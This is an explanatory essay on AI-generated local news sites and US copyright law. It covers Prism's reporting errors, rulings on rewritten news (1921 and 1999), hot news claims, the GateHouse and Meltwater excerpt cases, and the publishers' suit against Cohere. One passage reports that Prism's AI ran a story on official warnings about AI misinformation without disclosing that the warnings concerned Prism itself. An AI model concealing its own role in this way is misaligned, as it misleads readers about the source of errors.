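A roundup that nobody checks may do no harm for months, but unchecked news stories can do serious harm, as the Prism News network shows. Prism says that it covers 84 counties and that AI writes and publishes all its stories without human input, although its parent company says people supervise the operation as a whole. *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (Howard, 2026) described Prism as rewriting local reporting in northern Michigan.

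In the summer of 2026, monsoon rains flooded Gallup, a small city in New Mexico. While officials were dealing with the emergency, Prism reported that a woman had drowned in the flood. Matt Robinson, the city's tourism and marketing manager, told Source NM, a news outlet that covers the state, that she had drowned in a different flood the year before.

It was not an isolated mistake. Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* lists several others:

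- On July 18 Prism reported that two women had been robbed and beaten at a Walmart. The robbery happened in 2020. The story had about 250 shares on Facebook, and the police department put out a post urging people to rely on verified sources.
- In a story about a proposed data centre, Prism gave the wrong date for a city council vote. The Gallup Sun, the weekly paper that broke the story, had the right one.
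- Prism ran an article about officials' warnings that AI news was spreading misinformation about the floods. It didn't mention that the officials were talking about Prism.

Zachary Metzger, who directs Northwestern University's State of Local News Project, told Straight Arrow News that such errors are predictable. Where little local news exists, the software has little to draw on and ends up using articles that are a year or several years old without detecting their age. An editor in Gallup would probably have remembered the drowning, and an editor in another state could have checked the date.

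Owens's *The newsrooms operating without a human in the loop* summarises a Nieman Lab article on automated newsrooms, most of which claim to have several layers of AI review. Nobody independent regularly measures their accuracy, and most rely on readers to report mistakes. That might be tolerable when the mistake is a misspelt lake name, but a rumour about a death does harm before any reader reports it.

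None of this makes Prism liable for copyright infringement. Copyright law doesn't protect the fact that someone drowned, whatever year it happened, and it doesn't require publishers to be accurate.

### Do these sites fill gaps in coverage?

The best argument for AI local news is that many public meetings take place without a reporter. Nearly 3,500 American newspapers have closed since 2005. Northwestern's 2025 report counted 213 counties with no locally produced professional news and another 1,524 with only one source, according to Straight Arrow News.

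The Spy, which has covered Maryland's Eastern Shore since 2009, could previously follow only a handful of meetings a month. In The Spy's *Publisher Notes*, Dave Wheelan explains that AI now summarises the recordings and picks out issues that may deserve attention. A writer then checks the names, facts and quotations against the recording or transcript, and writes or edits the story. Wheelan expects to cover many more meetings this way.

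*Editor's Notebook* (2026), from the one-person site lexingtonky.news, argues that the real choice in Lexington, Kentucky, is "AI summary or nothing" because most council meetings in the city of 320,000 have no credentialed reporter present.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of the genealogy company Ancestry.com, hopes to do the same on a large scale. In October 2026 he launched Daily News, which lets people start a publication about their town and fill it with AI-written articles based on meeting transcripts and government documents. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News* found 45 publications on the platform, 11 of which had no local editor. Allen wants to replace lost newspapers and says people are applying from towns with a few hundred residents.

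The business model may favor cities over small towns. Editors pay Daily News at least $299 a month and try to recover it from subscriptions. If readers paid $5 a month, an editor would need at least 60 subscribers to break even, which would be much harder in a town of 300 people than in a city. One of the early editors, a part-time lawyer, runs the editions for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, which all have more reporters than a typical small town.

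Kennedy makes this objection about the whole industry. He noticed a sudden increase in AI outlets around Boston in the autumn of 2026, often competing with new local newsrooms, and says they are moving into communities that journalists already serve well. He adds that sites tend to look the same online, so an established newsroom has no obvious advantage over a new imitator. He also thinks AI publishers cannot do the civic part of the job, such as organising events and meeting people at the farmers' market.

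Kennedy also criticizes sites that don't copy anyone. South Shore News uses AI to report on government meetings in 19 communities south of Boston, and Kennedy (2026), in *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying to do …*, called its plan to charge for subscriptions "appalling". But some residents evidently wanted something they weren't getting elsewhere, since its founder, Justin Evans, had signed up 350 paying subscribers by June, according to a Boston Globe article that Kennedy cites. A better reason for concern is that Evans sits on the select board in Whitman, so he helps run a local government while publishing news about the area.

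Gallup's main newspaper, the Gallup Independent, closed in February 2026. Metzger suspects that such closures attracted Prism to several of its counties, but he doesn't consider the Gallup area a news desert because it still has a weekly paper and two public broadcasting stations.

The argument that AI sites fill gaps in local coverage is strong for sites that work from meetings, even in towns with a newspaper, because no small newsroom can attend everything. It is much weaker for sites that rewrite articles, because a reporter has already covered those stories. Rewriters can still claim to bring stories to more people, as Hrábková does for SignalNews, but they don't cover anything that was unreported. If Metzger is right about the cause of Prism's errors, rewriting also works worst in the places that most need news, because they have little recent reporting to rewrite.

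The Record has a small staff, so it must miss many village board and commission meetings. North Shore Weekly could cover those meetings from the villages' recordings and minutes, without using anything from The Record.

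## When a rewritten news story infringes: court rulings of 1921 and 1999

If North Shore Weekly rewrote The Record's stories, the copyright claim over the text will depend on how much the new versions differ from the originals. Two appeals courts have compared newspaper articles line by line with a rival's versions, one in a case about a scoop on German submarines and the other in a case about English digests of the Japanese business press.

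### The submarine story

On the morning of February 3, 1917, the New York Tribune published a long article by Louis Durant Edwards, a correspondent in Germany, about a new German submarine fleet. The Tribune had offered the Chicago Herald the exclusive right to run the article in Chicago. The Herald declined, so the Tribune sold the right to the Chicago Daily News, an afternoon paper. The Herald printed parts of the article that morning anyway, and the Daily News then refused to take it or pay for it.

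The Herald's version was about a tenth as long as the original and began with a paraphrase. Edwards had written that "three hundred, or more, submersibles have plunged into the waters of the North Sea". The Herald wrote that Germany "has plunged 300 or more submersibles into the North Sea". After that, the Herald mostly ran Edwards's sentences in quotation marks, with small changes, and it named him and the Tribune.

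The Tribune's publisher sued for copyright infringement. The Herald's publisher replied that it had taken only news, and too little of the article to matter. It did not dispute the facts, so there was no trial. It lost and appealed. Judge Alschuler (1921), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Chicago Record-Herald Co. v. Tribune Ass'n*, upheld the judgment.

Alschuler agreed that nobody can own news, and that the Tribune would generally have had no copyright case if the Herald had just stated the facts. But he thought a line like "They form the world's first diving battle fleet" did more than state a fact, and he praised its "felicity of wording and phrasing". He added that even if every sentence were factual, the arrangement and manner of telling were Edwards's own, and that the Herald had presented the facts "in the very garb wherein the author clothed them".

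He also rejected the argument about length, because "lines or inches" alone can't determine whether a copier took a substantial part. The Herald had credited the Tribune, but that didn't help its case. If anything, he thought, the credit would make readers believe that the Herald had permission. An AI site therefore can't rely on naming or linking to its source to excuse copied expression.

The ruling still appears to be good law, and it binds federal trial courts in Illinois. Congress replaced the copyright statute in 1976 but kept the rule that copyright protects expression, not facts. The ruling is also consistent with *Feist*, the Supreme Court's 1991 decision on facts, because Alschuler relied on Edwards's writing rather than his labour. Later judges have cited the Seventh Circuit's ruling with approval, as in *Pacific and Southern Co. v. Duncan*, a 1980s dispute over recordings of television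 news.

The 1921 ruling offers limited guidance on paraphrase, because the Herald copied most of what it took word for word and Edwards wrote in a more expressive style than most reporters who cover a village board. Alschuler also didn't discuss fair use, which any modern defendant would raise.

### The Japanese business abstracts

The other ruling deals with rewriting more directly. Comline Business Data sold English "abstracts" of news articles. It published about 17,000 of them in 1997, roughly a third from publications of Nihon Keizai Shimbun, the Japanese business publisher known as Nikkei. Comline's editors chose the articles, translators put them into English, and rewriters gave them a consistent style. The process took about 36 minutes per article.

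Nikkei sued Comline over 22 abstracts. Comline admitted working from Nikkei's articles but said it had taken only facts. The trial judge found that all 22 infringed. On appeal, the Second Circuit compared the texts afresh and held that 20 infringed and two did not (Judge Walker, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Business Data, Inc.*, 1999).

The 20 abstracts followed Nikkei's articles sentence by sentence, in the same order, though Comline occasionally merged two sentences, split one, or moved a fact from one sentence to another. On average, an abstract used about two-thirds of the protected material in the original.

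The two lawful abstracts escaped for quite different reasons:

- Exhibit 12E used nearly all the facts in Nikkei's article, but put them in a different order, in differently built sentences and in different words. Walker held that it took no protected expression at all.
- Exhibit 21E copied the structure of its source just as closely as the 20 infringing abstracts did, but it covered only the first paragraph of a six-paragraph article, or about 20% of the material. Walker called it "a close call" and warned that he was not setting a 20% rule.

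Replacing every word of a news story therefore does not avoid infringement if the rewrite keeps the story's structure. Comline's abstracts translated Nikkei's Japanese articles into English but kept the order of the facts, the way Nikkei grouped them and the structure of its sentences. A language model that rewords an English article one sentence at a time does something fairly similar.

The Herald infringed with a tenth of an article while Exhibit 21E did not infringe with a fifth, most likely because the originals were written differently. Walker said that a copier must take more to infringe when a work mixes protected and unprotected material, and Nikkei's articles consisted "almost entirely" of reported facts. The Herald had picked out some of Edwards's more vivid lines. A short extract from a colourful feature is therefore riskier to copy than the same amount of a company earnings report.

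Comline also argued that 20 abstracts were trivial compared with the 17,000 abstracts it published, or the 90,000 articles Nikkei published, in a year. Walker rejected both comparisons because the law protects each article separately. By the same reasoning, a network of 175 outlets could not excuse copied stories by pointing to the ones it didn't copy.

Comline's fair use defence also failed. The abstracts did report news, but Walker found that they added almost nothing new and competed with Nikkei's own articles. He corrected the trial judge, however, for counting it against Comline that it took the "crucial facts". Walker held that crucial facts get no more protection than minor ones, which matters to any newsroom with a scoop.

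Nikkei also won an injunction. Comline complained that the order was too broad and violated the freedom of the press. Walker kept it, but reworded it to clarify that it covered only abstracts "substantially similar to the copyrighted elements" of an article. The Record could cite this order as a model if it wanted one that covered future stories, though it would not prevent a new dispute over each story.

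*Comline* is still good law in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It doesn't bind judges in Illinois, though they may find it persuasive. Go Syfert's *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc.*, a page in an online case database, lists later decisions including *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014), in which the Second Circuit ruled that Bloomberg had made fair use of a recording of a company's call with analysts. The judges distinguished *Comline*, whose defendants "had simply translated Japanese business articles into English", but did not question it. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol* probably strengthens *Comline* on fair use.

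### One council story and three versions of it

Suppose that a reporter in Alder Grove, an invented village, writes this:

> Alder Grove's oldest bridge has outlived four mayors, but it may not survive the budget. The village board voted 4–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street footbridge on June 1 instead of spending $310,000 to repair it. Trustee Ann Petrov, who crossed it every day as a schoolgirl, cast the deciding vote and then stared at her hands. Within minutes, residents in the back row were passing a hat around to pay for a lawyer.

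If an AI site runs the same four sentences verbatim under its own staff byline, it has taken the facts, the words, the order and the reporter's choice of details. The reporter's paper would have little trouble proving copying, since nobody else is likely to have written the line about the mayors. A court would almost certainly find substantial similarity. Fair use would be a weak defence because the site serves the same news to the same readers.

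**A close paraphrase.** The site publishes this instead:

> The oldest bridge in Alder Grove has outlasted four mayors but may not survive the budget. On Tuesday, trustees voted 4 to 3 to close the Mill Street footbridge from June 1 rather than find $310,000 for repairs. Ann Petrov, who used to walk over it to school each day, cast the deciding vote and then looked down at her hands. Minutes later, people at the back were collecting money in a hat to hire a lawyer.

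The rewrite shares hardly a phrase with the original, but each sentence serves the same purpose as its counterpart. It keeps the joke in the opening line and the details of the hands and the hat. Anyone may report the fact that Petrov looked at her hands, but the reporter chose that moment out of a long meeting and placed it straight after the vote. Comline copied this sort of choice. A court would probably find infringement here, though with less confidence than for the verbatim copy. The site would argue that the events happened in that order and that a four-sentence story contains little to protect.

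That argument would be much stronger if the original had been plainer. If the reporter had written only that the board voted 4–3 on Tuesday to close the bridge, which needs $310,000 in repairs, there would be few other ways to say it. A court might then allow a rewrite nearly as close to the original as this one.

**A version written only from the facts.** The site publishes this:

> Residents of Alder Grove are raising money for a lawyer after the village board decided to close a footbridge. The Mill Street bridge needs $310,000 in repairs. Trustees voted 4–3 on Tuesday against paying for them, with Ann Petrov in the majority. The bridge closes on June 1.

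This keeps most of the facts, including the fundraising, which may have been the reporter's exclusive. It has a different lead and order, and drops the joke and the scene. It resembles Exhibit 12E, and a court would very probably find that it doesn't infringe, even if the site's software had no other source.

An AI publisher has some control over which of these versions it gets. If it tells the model to reword an article, it will probably get something like the close paraphrase. If the software first reduces the article to a list of facts and the model then writes from the list alone, the result should be much closer to the last version. The software would still have copied the article to make the list, so the publisher would need a defence for that copy.

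### The hot news claim

The reporter who sat through the meeting might well feel cheated by the last version too. The hot news claim, which is separate from copyright, addresses that grievance. Kennedy describes The Record's suit as a copyright case and mentions no such claim. If The Record tried to add one, it would face serious obstacles.

The claim comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, the combatants would not let INS, a wire service, send reports from the European battlefields, according to the teaching text *An Introduction to Intellectual Property Law for First-Year Property Students*. INS instead took war news from its rival, the Associated Press, by reading AP stories on bulletin boards and in the early editions of AP members' papers. It then telegraphed the stories to its own customers, sometimes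 verbatim and sometimes rewritten. Because of the time difference, its West Coast customers could print AP's news before AP's own members there did.

AP had not copyrighted its stories, and copyright would not have protected the news in them anyway. The Court nevertheless held that a news gatherer has a "quasi property" in its news against a competitor, though not against the public. INS was trying "to reap where it has not sown", which was unfair competition. Rewriting the stories and leaving out AP's name made the wrong worse, but INS would have lost even without that. The Court allowed news agencies to use a rival's story as a tip for their own investigation, as AP itself had done. By that standard, a site that saw The Record's story and then called the village clerk would have a much stronger defense than one that only reworded the story.

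The decision is no longer binding because it rested on federal judge-made law that the Supreme Court largely abolished in 1938. A hot news claim now has to come from state law. Illinois recognises a related claim. In 1983 its highest court ruled that the Chicago Board of Trade could not base a futures contract on Dow Jones's stock averages without permission.

State law then runs into the 1976 Copyright Act, which displaces, or "preempts", state claims that do copyright's job. Judge Sack (2011), in *Barclays Capital Inc. v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc.*, sets out the test. The Act displaces a state claim if both of these conditions hold:

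- The work is of a kind that copyright covers. A news article is, and this takes in the facts inside it, even though copyright doesn't protect them.
- The state would be protecting a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's, such as the right to stop others from reproducing or distributing the work.

A complaint that a rival republished a newspaper's facts meets both conditions, so copyright law stops the states from protecting those facts even though it doesn't protect them itself. This is a little perverse, but Congress wanted facts to stay free for anyone to use, and a state could otherwise restrict their use.

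A narrow exception covers claims that require something more than copying. A House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act said that states should be able to act against a competitor's "consistent pattern of unauthorized appropriation" of hot news. Courts have had to decide how far the exception extends, and the news gatherers lost both leading cases.

*National Basketball Association v. Motorola* (1997) concerned a Motorola pager that showed basketball scores two or three minutes after the play. The NBA, which planned a similar service, won at trial, but the Second Circuit reversed. It held that a hot news claim survives only if the information is time-sensitive, the defendant is free-riding, and the free-riding threatens the existence of the plaintiff's product. Motorola's partner paid its own people to follow the games on television and radio and enter the scores, so there was no free-riding.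 The closest equivalent in local news is a site that transcribes village meetings itself.

*Barclays* was a harder case. Three investment firms spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research and, before the market opened, sent clients recommendations to buy or sell shares. Theflyonthewall.com (Fly), a subscription news service, obtained the recommendations and published them as headlines. The trial judge ordered Fly to wait to publish them until half an hour after the market opened or, for later reports, two hours after their release. Sack reversed the order. Cahill's *Second Circuit Holds Financial Firms' Claim for "Hot News" Misappropriation Preempted* (2011), a law firm's summary, points to his distinction between making news and breaking it. The firms made news by issuing a recommendation, and Fly reported it.

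According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority treated a widely used five-part test from the *NBA* opinion as a passing remark that did not bind them. Judge Raggi agreed that the claim failed but wanted to keep the test.

The firms had also sued Fly for copyright infringement over passages it had copied from 17 research reports. They won that claim easily, and Fly did not appeal that ruling.

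The Record would have a better hot news claim than the banks did. It gathers news about other people, as AP did, and North Shore Weekly competes with it for the same readers. If the site did little more than reword The Record's stories, that would look like free-riding. But The Record would also have to show that the practice threatened its existence, and a newsroom with $440,000 in revenue might find that hard to prove without evidence of lost readers or donors. Many of its stories may also not be urgent enough, because a story such as one about a bridge closure in June is still news days later.

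An Illinois judge might also be less receptive than one in New York. *NBA* and *Barclays* don't bind Illinois courts, so even the narrow exception is open to argument there. The Seventh Circuit said in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which the *NBA* judges later cited, that states may not give special protection to uncopyrightable facts in works of authorship.

Even if the Record won, it might not gain much. The Supreme Court meant only to make a competitor wait until the news had lost its commercial value, and the order against Fly would have delayed most headlines by ten hours or less. Under a similar order, North Shore Weekly could still publish its version within a day.

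## Sites that excerpt other outlets' news: the GateHouse and Associated Press lawsuits

Some sites copy a newspaper's headlines and opening lines word for word, instead of rewriting the stories, and link to the rest. This copying is easy to prove, so the argument is mostly about fair use, particularly whether the link helps the newspaper enough to excuse the excerpt. Two publishers sued over automated excerpts before language models made rewriting easy. GateHouse Media settled with The New York Times Company in 2009, and the Associated Press (AP) beat Meltwater, a news monitoring service, in 2013.

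### GateHouse and the Newton headlines

In late 2008 the Boston Globe's website, Boston.com, launched the first of its "Your Town" pages, for the suburb of Newton. The page collected stories from the Globe, local blogs and other newspapers, including two that GateHouse published in Newton. Boston.com's software read GateHouse's RSS feeds, machine-readable lists of its latest stories. For each story it displayed the headline, the opening line and a link.

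GateHouse sued the Times Company, which owned the Globe, in federal court in Massachusetts on December 22, 2008. In its *Amended Complaint* (2009), GateHouse accused Boston.com of publishing "unauthorized verbatim copies" of its headlines and ledes (the openings of news stories). The Digital Media Law Project's case file, *GateHouse Media v. New York Times Company* (2008), also lists claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement, false advertising and unfair competition.

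GateHouse also objected to the links because they led straight to individual stories, so readers bypassed ads on the site, according to MediaPost's *GateHouse Media Sues New York Times For Infringement*. This complaint was weaker, since those readers still landed on a GateHouse page, which could carry its own ads.

Catherine Mathis, a Times Company spokeswoman, said that hundreds of news sites did the same thing and that linking "benefits both Web users and the originating site". But Greg Reibman, who edited one of the Newton papers, said in an affidavit quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that if the Globe wanted to compete in Newton, it should "hire and pay their own journalists".

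Judge Young refused to grant a temporary restraining order but put the case on a very fast schedule, with a trial on January 26, 2009. The companies settled the day before, on these terms:

- GateHouse would set up a technical barrier against copying from its sites and feeds, and the Times Company would not get around it.
- The Times Company would stop using GateHouse's feeds and delete the old headlines and ledes.
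- Each company could still link to the other's stories.
- Neither paid damages or admitted wrongdoing, as GateHouse Media and The New York Times Company (2009) announced jointly.

People disagreed about whether Boston.com could still copy a headline by hand. In *Some confusing language in the GateHouse linking settlement*, Benton (2009) thought that a person would have to write a new headline and summary for each link. A GateHouse executive told Nieman Lab (2009) that the chain supported linking, but that the settlement barred the Globe from doing the same aggregation by hand. EFF stressed that the Times Company had not agreed to stop linking by other means, such as typing in the link text.

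If Benton was right, the terms would barely hinder an AI site. In 2009 an editor had to spend time on each new summary, but a language model can write one in seconds.

### Why the settlement set no precedent

Young dismissed the case after the companies settled, without deciding whether the excerpts infringed copyright or were fair use, so his order set no precedent on that question for later judges to follow or find persuasive. Either company might have settled to avoid the cost of a trial. The Record therefore can't cite the settlement to show that excerpts are unlawful, nor can Surround Sound cite it to show that links are enough to make them lawful.

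The settlement could still affect how other companies behave. David Ardia, who directed the Citizen Media Law Project, told MediaPost that GateHouse had got "everything it wants" and that other media companies would ask how the two had worked it out. A commentator at Nieman Lab called the outcome "almost unrelentingly bad" because the Times Company had given up a practice that many people considered lawful, which might encourage more lawsuits. But eSchool News' *Copyright settlement leaves questions* (2009) pointed out that the question of how much text an aggregator may copy remained open.

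### What Meltwater copied from AP

Four years later, a judge answered that question for one company, Meltwater, which sold a monitoring service to businesses, nonprofits and government agencies for thousands of dollars a year. Its software scanned about 162,000 news sites a day, and most customers received an email each weekday listing stories that contained their chosen keywords. Each entry usually had a linked headline, the name of the source, up to 300 characters from the story's opening and about 140 characters around the keyword.

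The Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative owned by more than 1,400 American newspapers, sued Meltwater in New York in February 2012. AP said it was not attacking aggregators in general or challenging anyone's right to publish headlines and links, according to *AP files suit against Meltwater as decision given on licences*.

*The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.* concerned 33 articles, and Judge Cote (2013) found that Meltwater took between 4.5% and 61% of each. The share varied mainly because the excerpts were all of similar length, while the articles ran from 75 to 1,321 words. The shortest article had four sentences, and Meltwater's excerpt included nearly all of the first two.

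Meltwater didn't deny copying protected expression. It argued that the copying was fair use because its service worked like a search engine, showing people short extracts to direct them to the source. Cote rejected this defence on March 20, 2013, without a trial.

Meltwater may have conceded too much by not contesting infringement. It pointed out that one of the abstracts in *Comline*, the 1999 case about Japanese business news, took about a fifth of an article's material without infringing. Cote replied that this had little relevance given Meltwater's concession. A site that copied only 5% of a long article could contest infringement. In Illinois, however, it would have to address the 1921 submarine ruling, in which the Herald lost over a version about a tenth as long as the original.

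### The click-through evidence

Meltwater's customers hardly ever clicked on the links in its excerpts, which suggests that the excerpts did little to direct people to the source. On average, customers followed about 0.08% of the links displayed for the 33 articles. Nobody clicked on 26 of the articles. The other seven received 21 clicks in total, 12 of them on a story about Medicare fraud.

Meltwater said that its American customers had clicked through to stories millions of times in the first half of 2012. But it didn't say how many links it had shown them, so Cote couldn't calculate a click-through rate. AP had repeatedly asked for more data, and Meltwater had refused, partly on the grounds that collecting it would be burdensome, though one of its managers thought the job might take 24 to 36 hours. A defendant has to prove fair use, so the missing data counted against Meltwater.

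A group of newspaper publishers supporting AP cited a report that put Google News's click-through rate at 56%, far above Meltwater's 0.08%. But the Google figure probably counts visitors who clicked on anything at all, whereas Meltwater's counts clicks on one item in what could be a very long list, so the two may not be comparable. Cote acknowledged that a rate for each whole email might be more telling, but Meltwater hadn't supplied that either.

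Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* objected that people might not have clicked through to AP's stories because Meltwater's software picked irrelevant ones or because the stories weren't very good. This is reasonable, since AP didn't lose a reader if the customer never wanted the story. It is harder to explain away the sales advice of one Meltwater employee, who suggested telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article".

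### How Cote weighed the four factors

**Purpose.** Cote assumed that search engines make a transformative use of what they copy, because they help people find things. Meltwater relied on two rulings in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed image search engines to display thumbnails of photographs. But she found that Meltwater was really an online version of the old press clipping service. It charged high fees, was closed to the public, added no commentary to the excerpts and advertised itself as "News at a glance". The statute's mention of news reporting didn't help Meltwater, because AP had done the reporting.

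**Nature of the work.** This was the only factor that favoured Meltwater. AP's articles were factual and already published.

Cote thought that the amount Meltwater copied weighed strongly against it, because it always took the lede. AP's standards editor had said that a lede conveys "the heart of the story", and Cote added that writing one takes considerable skill. Meltwater objected that two of the ledes were teasers that didn't summarise the news, but she thought this only showed how creative they were. Meltwater also took more than it needed to help people find articles. Sample excerpts from Google News alerts were about half as long as Meltwater's, and Meltwater's own Canadian service sent only headlines.

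Under the fourth factor, a court asks whether the copy substitutes for the original, and what would happen to the original's market if everyone copied in the same way. Other kinds of harm don't count. For example, a scathing review that quotes a book can ruin its sales, but that harm doesn't count because the review doesn't substitute for the book.

Meltwater's excerpts were a fairly direct substitute for something AP already sold. AP licensed its stories to other clipping services, and one licence covered headlines and the first 140 characters. Meltwater had won what it called a "mega-contract" from a company that paid AP for a licence, and had bid against AP for work from the House of Representatives.

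A copyright owner can always say that it lost the fee the copier should have paid, so this argument risks being circular. Courts therefore count lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". AP easily met that test because it already had a licensing business.

Meltwater also argued that AP had implicitly permitted the copying by not requiring the newspapers that ran its stories to use robots.txt, a file that asks automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. Cote rejected this argument too. She reasoned that copyright owners don't have to take steps in advance to prevent copying, and that nothing suggested robots.txt could specify how much copying an owner would accept. Under her reasoning, a small newsroom that has never set up robots.txt has not thereby agreed to let AI sites copy its stories.

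### How the AP case ended

Meltwater (2013) said the ruling misapplied fair use, and the company planned to appeal. In April AP dropped its hot news claim and a claim that Meltwater had removed copyright information, but kept the right to bring them again. Poynter (2013) reported in July that the two had agreed to end the litigation and develop products together. They then dismissed the remaining claims, and each paid its own costs, according to Justia's *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc. et al* (2012).

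No appeals court reviewed Cote's reasoning. A federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, so a judge in Illinois could follow *Meltwater* or ignore it. The decision is still likely to come up if Surround Sound argues that it helps readers find The Record, because few rulings deal so thoroughly with news excerpts.

### Comparison with a free AI local news site

A free AI local news site is more like Boston.com's Newton page than like Meltwater, because it offers residents news of their own town. But GateHouse's case never reached a ruling, so such a site has to be judged mostly by Cote's reasoning about Meltwater, a rather different business.

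To argue that it sends readers to its sources, a site first needs to link to them. Boston.com and Meltwater both did, and SignalNews does so with its AI summaries. Kennedy doesn't say whether North Shore Weekly links to The Record. If it doesn't, Surround Sound can hardly make that argument.

The share of an article that an excerpt takes depends on the article's length. Three hundred characters is roughly 50 words, which is 5% of a 1,000-word feature but a third of a 150-word police brief. Local newsrooms publish many short items, so even a brief excerpt might contain most of what a reader wanted to know. A site that has a model write new sentences may copy no wording at all, and so might not need a fair use defence.

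An AI site probably competes for readers more directly than Meltwater did. Meltwater's customers were mostly communications professionals looking for mentions of their organisations, while North Shore Weekly and The Record are both aimed at readers in the same eight communities. They compete less directly for money, since North Shore Weekly seeks it from advertisers and The Record from readers.

The Record's case looks weaker than AP's on licensing. AP earned more than $75 million a year from digital and commercial licences and had customers who paid for excerpts. A newsroom of The Record's size probably has no such customers, so it would have to show that it lost readers and donations, or that a licensing market for local news is likely to develop.

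A site that adds its own reporting has a better claim to a new purpose. It might call the village clerk or explain how a vote fits with last year's budget. But the addition has to relate to the excerpt. Meltwater gave its customers charts of where and how often the press mentioned them, and Cote treated the charts as a separate service that did not excuse the copying. Similarly, an AI site's original report on a school board meeting would not excuse an excerpt from another outlet's story about a fire.

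The best fair use argument for an AI site is that it sends readers to the original source, which Meltwater only claimed to do. The site is free and open to everyone, shows a sentence or two, and names and links to a newsroom that many of its readers had never heard of. Nobody sells licences for local headlines, so the newsroom loses no licensing fees and gains some visitors. *Meltwater* leaves room for this argument, because Judge Cote accepted that pointing people to a source can be transformative and objected to features, such as the high price, that a free site doesn't have.

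But she also held that even a genuine search engine must justify what it displays. The site would need evidence that its readers follow the links and that it copies no more than it needs to interest them. Being free could even hurt its case, because readers can easily substitute a free summary for a free local story. The site's design would matter too, because people are more likely to stay and read on a page that looks like a newspaper's front page than on a list of search results.

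The AI site can count how often its readers click on a link to the source, and the newsroom's own analytics will usually show how many visitors came from the AI site. No court has said what click-through rate would be high enough. If one reader in five clicked through, the site would have a respectable argument that it was sending readers to the source, but it would struggle to show this at a rate close to Meltwater's.

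## AI summaries of news: the publishers' lawsuit against Cohere

Meltwater's software could only copy sentences from AP's stories, but a language model can rewrite a whole article. In February 2025, 14 news and magazine publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in federal court in New York over software that does this. They include Condé Nast, The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and the Toronto Star (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). The lead plaintiff, Advance Local Media, publishes The Oregonian.

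The claim in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* that matters most to a local newsroom concerns "substitutive summaries", the publishers' term for AI summaries so full that a reader doesn't need to open the original. Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss that claim in November 2025, but the publishers have not yet proved it.

### How Cohere's system uses articles

Cohere sells a family of language models called Command, mainly to businesses. A model by itself has no information newer than its training text, so it goes out of date quickly. Cohere's remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks things up before the model answers. Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025) describes roughly these steps:

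1. A user types a question or a request.
2. Cohere's search tool finds web pages that seem relevant and selects some of them.
3. The software copies the text of those pages and adds it to the user's question.
4. The model writes an answer from the combined text.

An AI news site can work in much the same way, except that no reader starts the process.

Outsiders can't normally see the third step, but one version of Cohere's chat service had a panel called "Under the Hood" that displayed the retrieved text. Cohere called these texts "snippets", though the publishers say they were generally whole articles. In one example, Business Insider published a story about Disney's search for a chief executive at 11:08 am. Cohere's software apparently copied it at 12:55 pm, and by 1:14 pm the model had given nearly all of it to an investigator working for the publishers. The answer included the notice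 that the story was only for subscribers.

The software sometimes used much older copies. It supplied a 2019 Newsday article from a copy made in December 2021, although the web address the article was copied from no longer worked. Taking down a page therefore doesn't necessarily stop a system from using its text.

Investigators sometimes received an article without asking for it by name. One asked generally about the strain on transit funding in Miami-Dade County and received a complete Miami Herald story with one sentence slightly changed. A model can condense or reword retrieved text instead of copying it, and the publishers say that Cohere could have added filters against copying.

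### What the summaries had in common with the articles

In other cases Command did rewrite. When an investigator asked about Portland's schools stopping teachers from talking about politics, the software retrieved an Oregonian article on a new rule about classroom displays. The publishers matched five passages of the model's summary to passages in the article, including these:

| The Oregonian | Command's summary |
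|---|---|
| displays "must be related to approved curriculum" | displays "must be tied to approved curriculum" |
| "districtwide upheaval last spring" | "a dust-up in the district in June 2024" |
| "drawing pushback from its vocal teachers' union" | "has faced backlash from the teachers' union" |

The summary also kept the article's order, giving the new rule first, then the dispute that led to it, then the union's reaction and formal grievance. Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) calls this structure neither chronological nor obvious.

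Cohere can reasonably attribute some of these similarities to causes other than copying. Reporters often put the news first, the background second and the reaction third, and "approved curriculum" probably comes from the school district's rule. The publishers' best evidence is probably the number of matching passages, since no single phrase in the table is strong evidence by itself.

In a similar example, a Toronto Star story about stolen concert tickets opened with the title of a Taylor Swift song, "This is why we can't have nice things". Command's summary left out the joke but otherwise followed the story closely. It introduced the same ticket holder, moved on to other fans' complaints on social media, gave Ticketmaster's response and ended with fans saying that the company should have acted sooner. Cohere calculated that the copied and paraphrased material came to only 19.9% of the article.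 The publishers countered with another summary, in which they counted 140 of the 201 words as copied or paraphrased from a 307-word article.

### The ruling of November 2025

In its motion to dismiss, Cohere challenged only the claim over summaries, its liability for what users do with the software, and the trademark claims. McMahon ruled against it on all of them. Cohere did not challenge the claims over training, copies made during retrieval, or outputs that reproduced articles in full or in large part, according to *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, a statement from the News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade association.

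Cohere argued that Command's summaries take only the facts from the articles and put them into "new and original sentences". It said the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and that any expression they copied was too little to matter.

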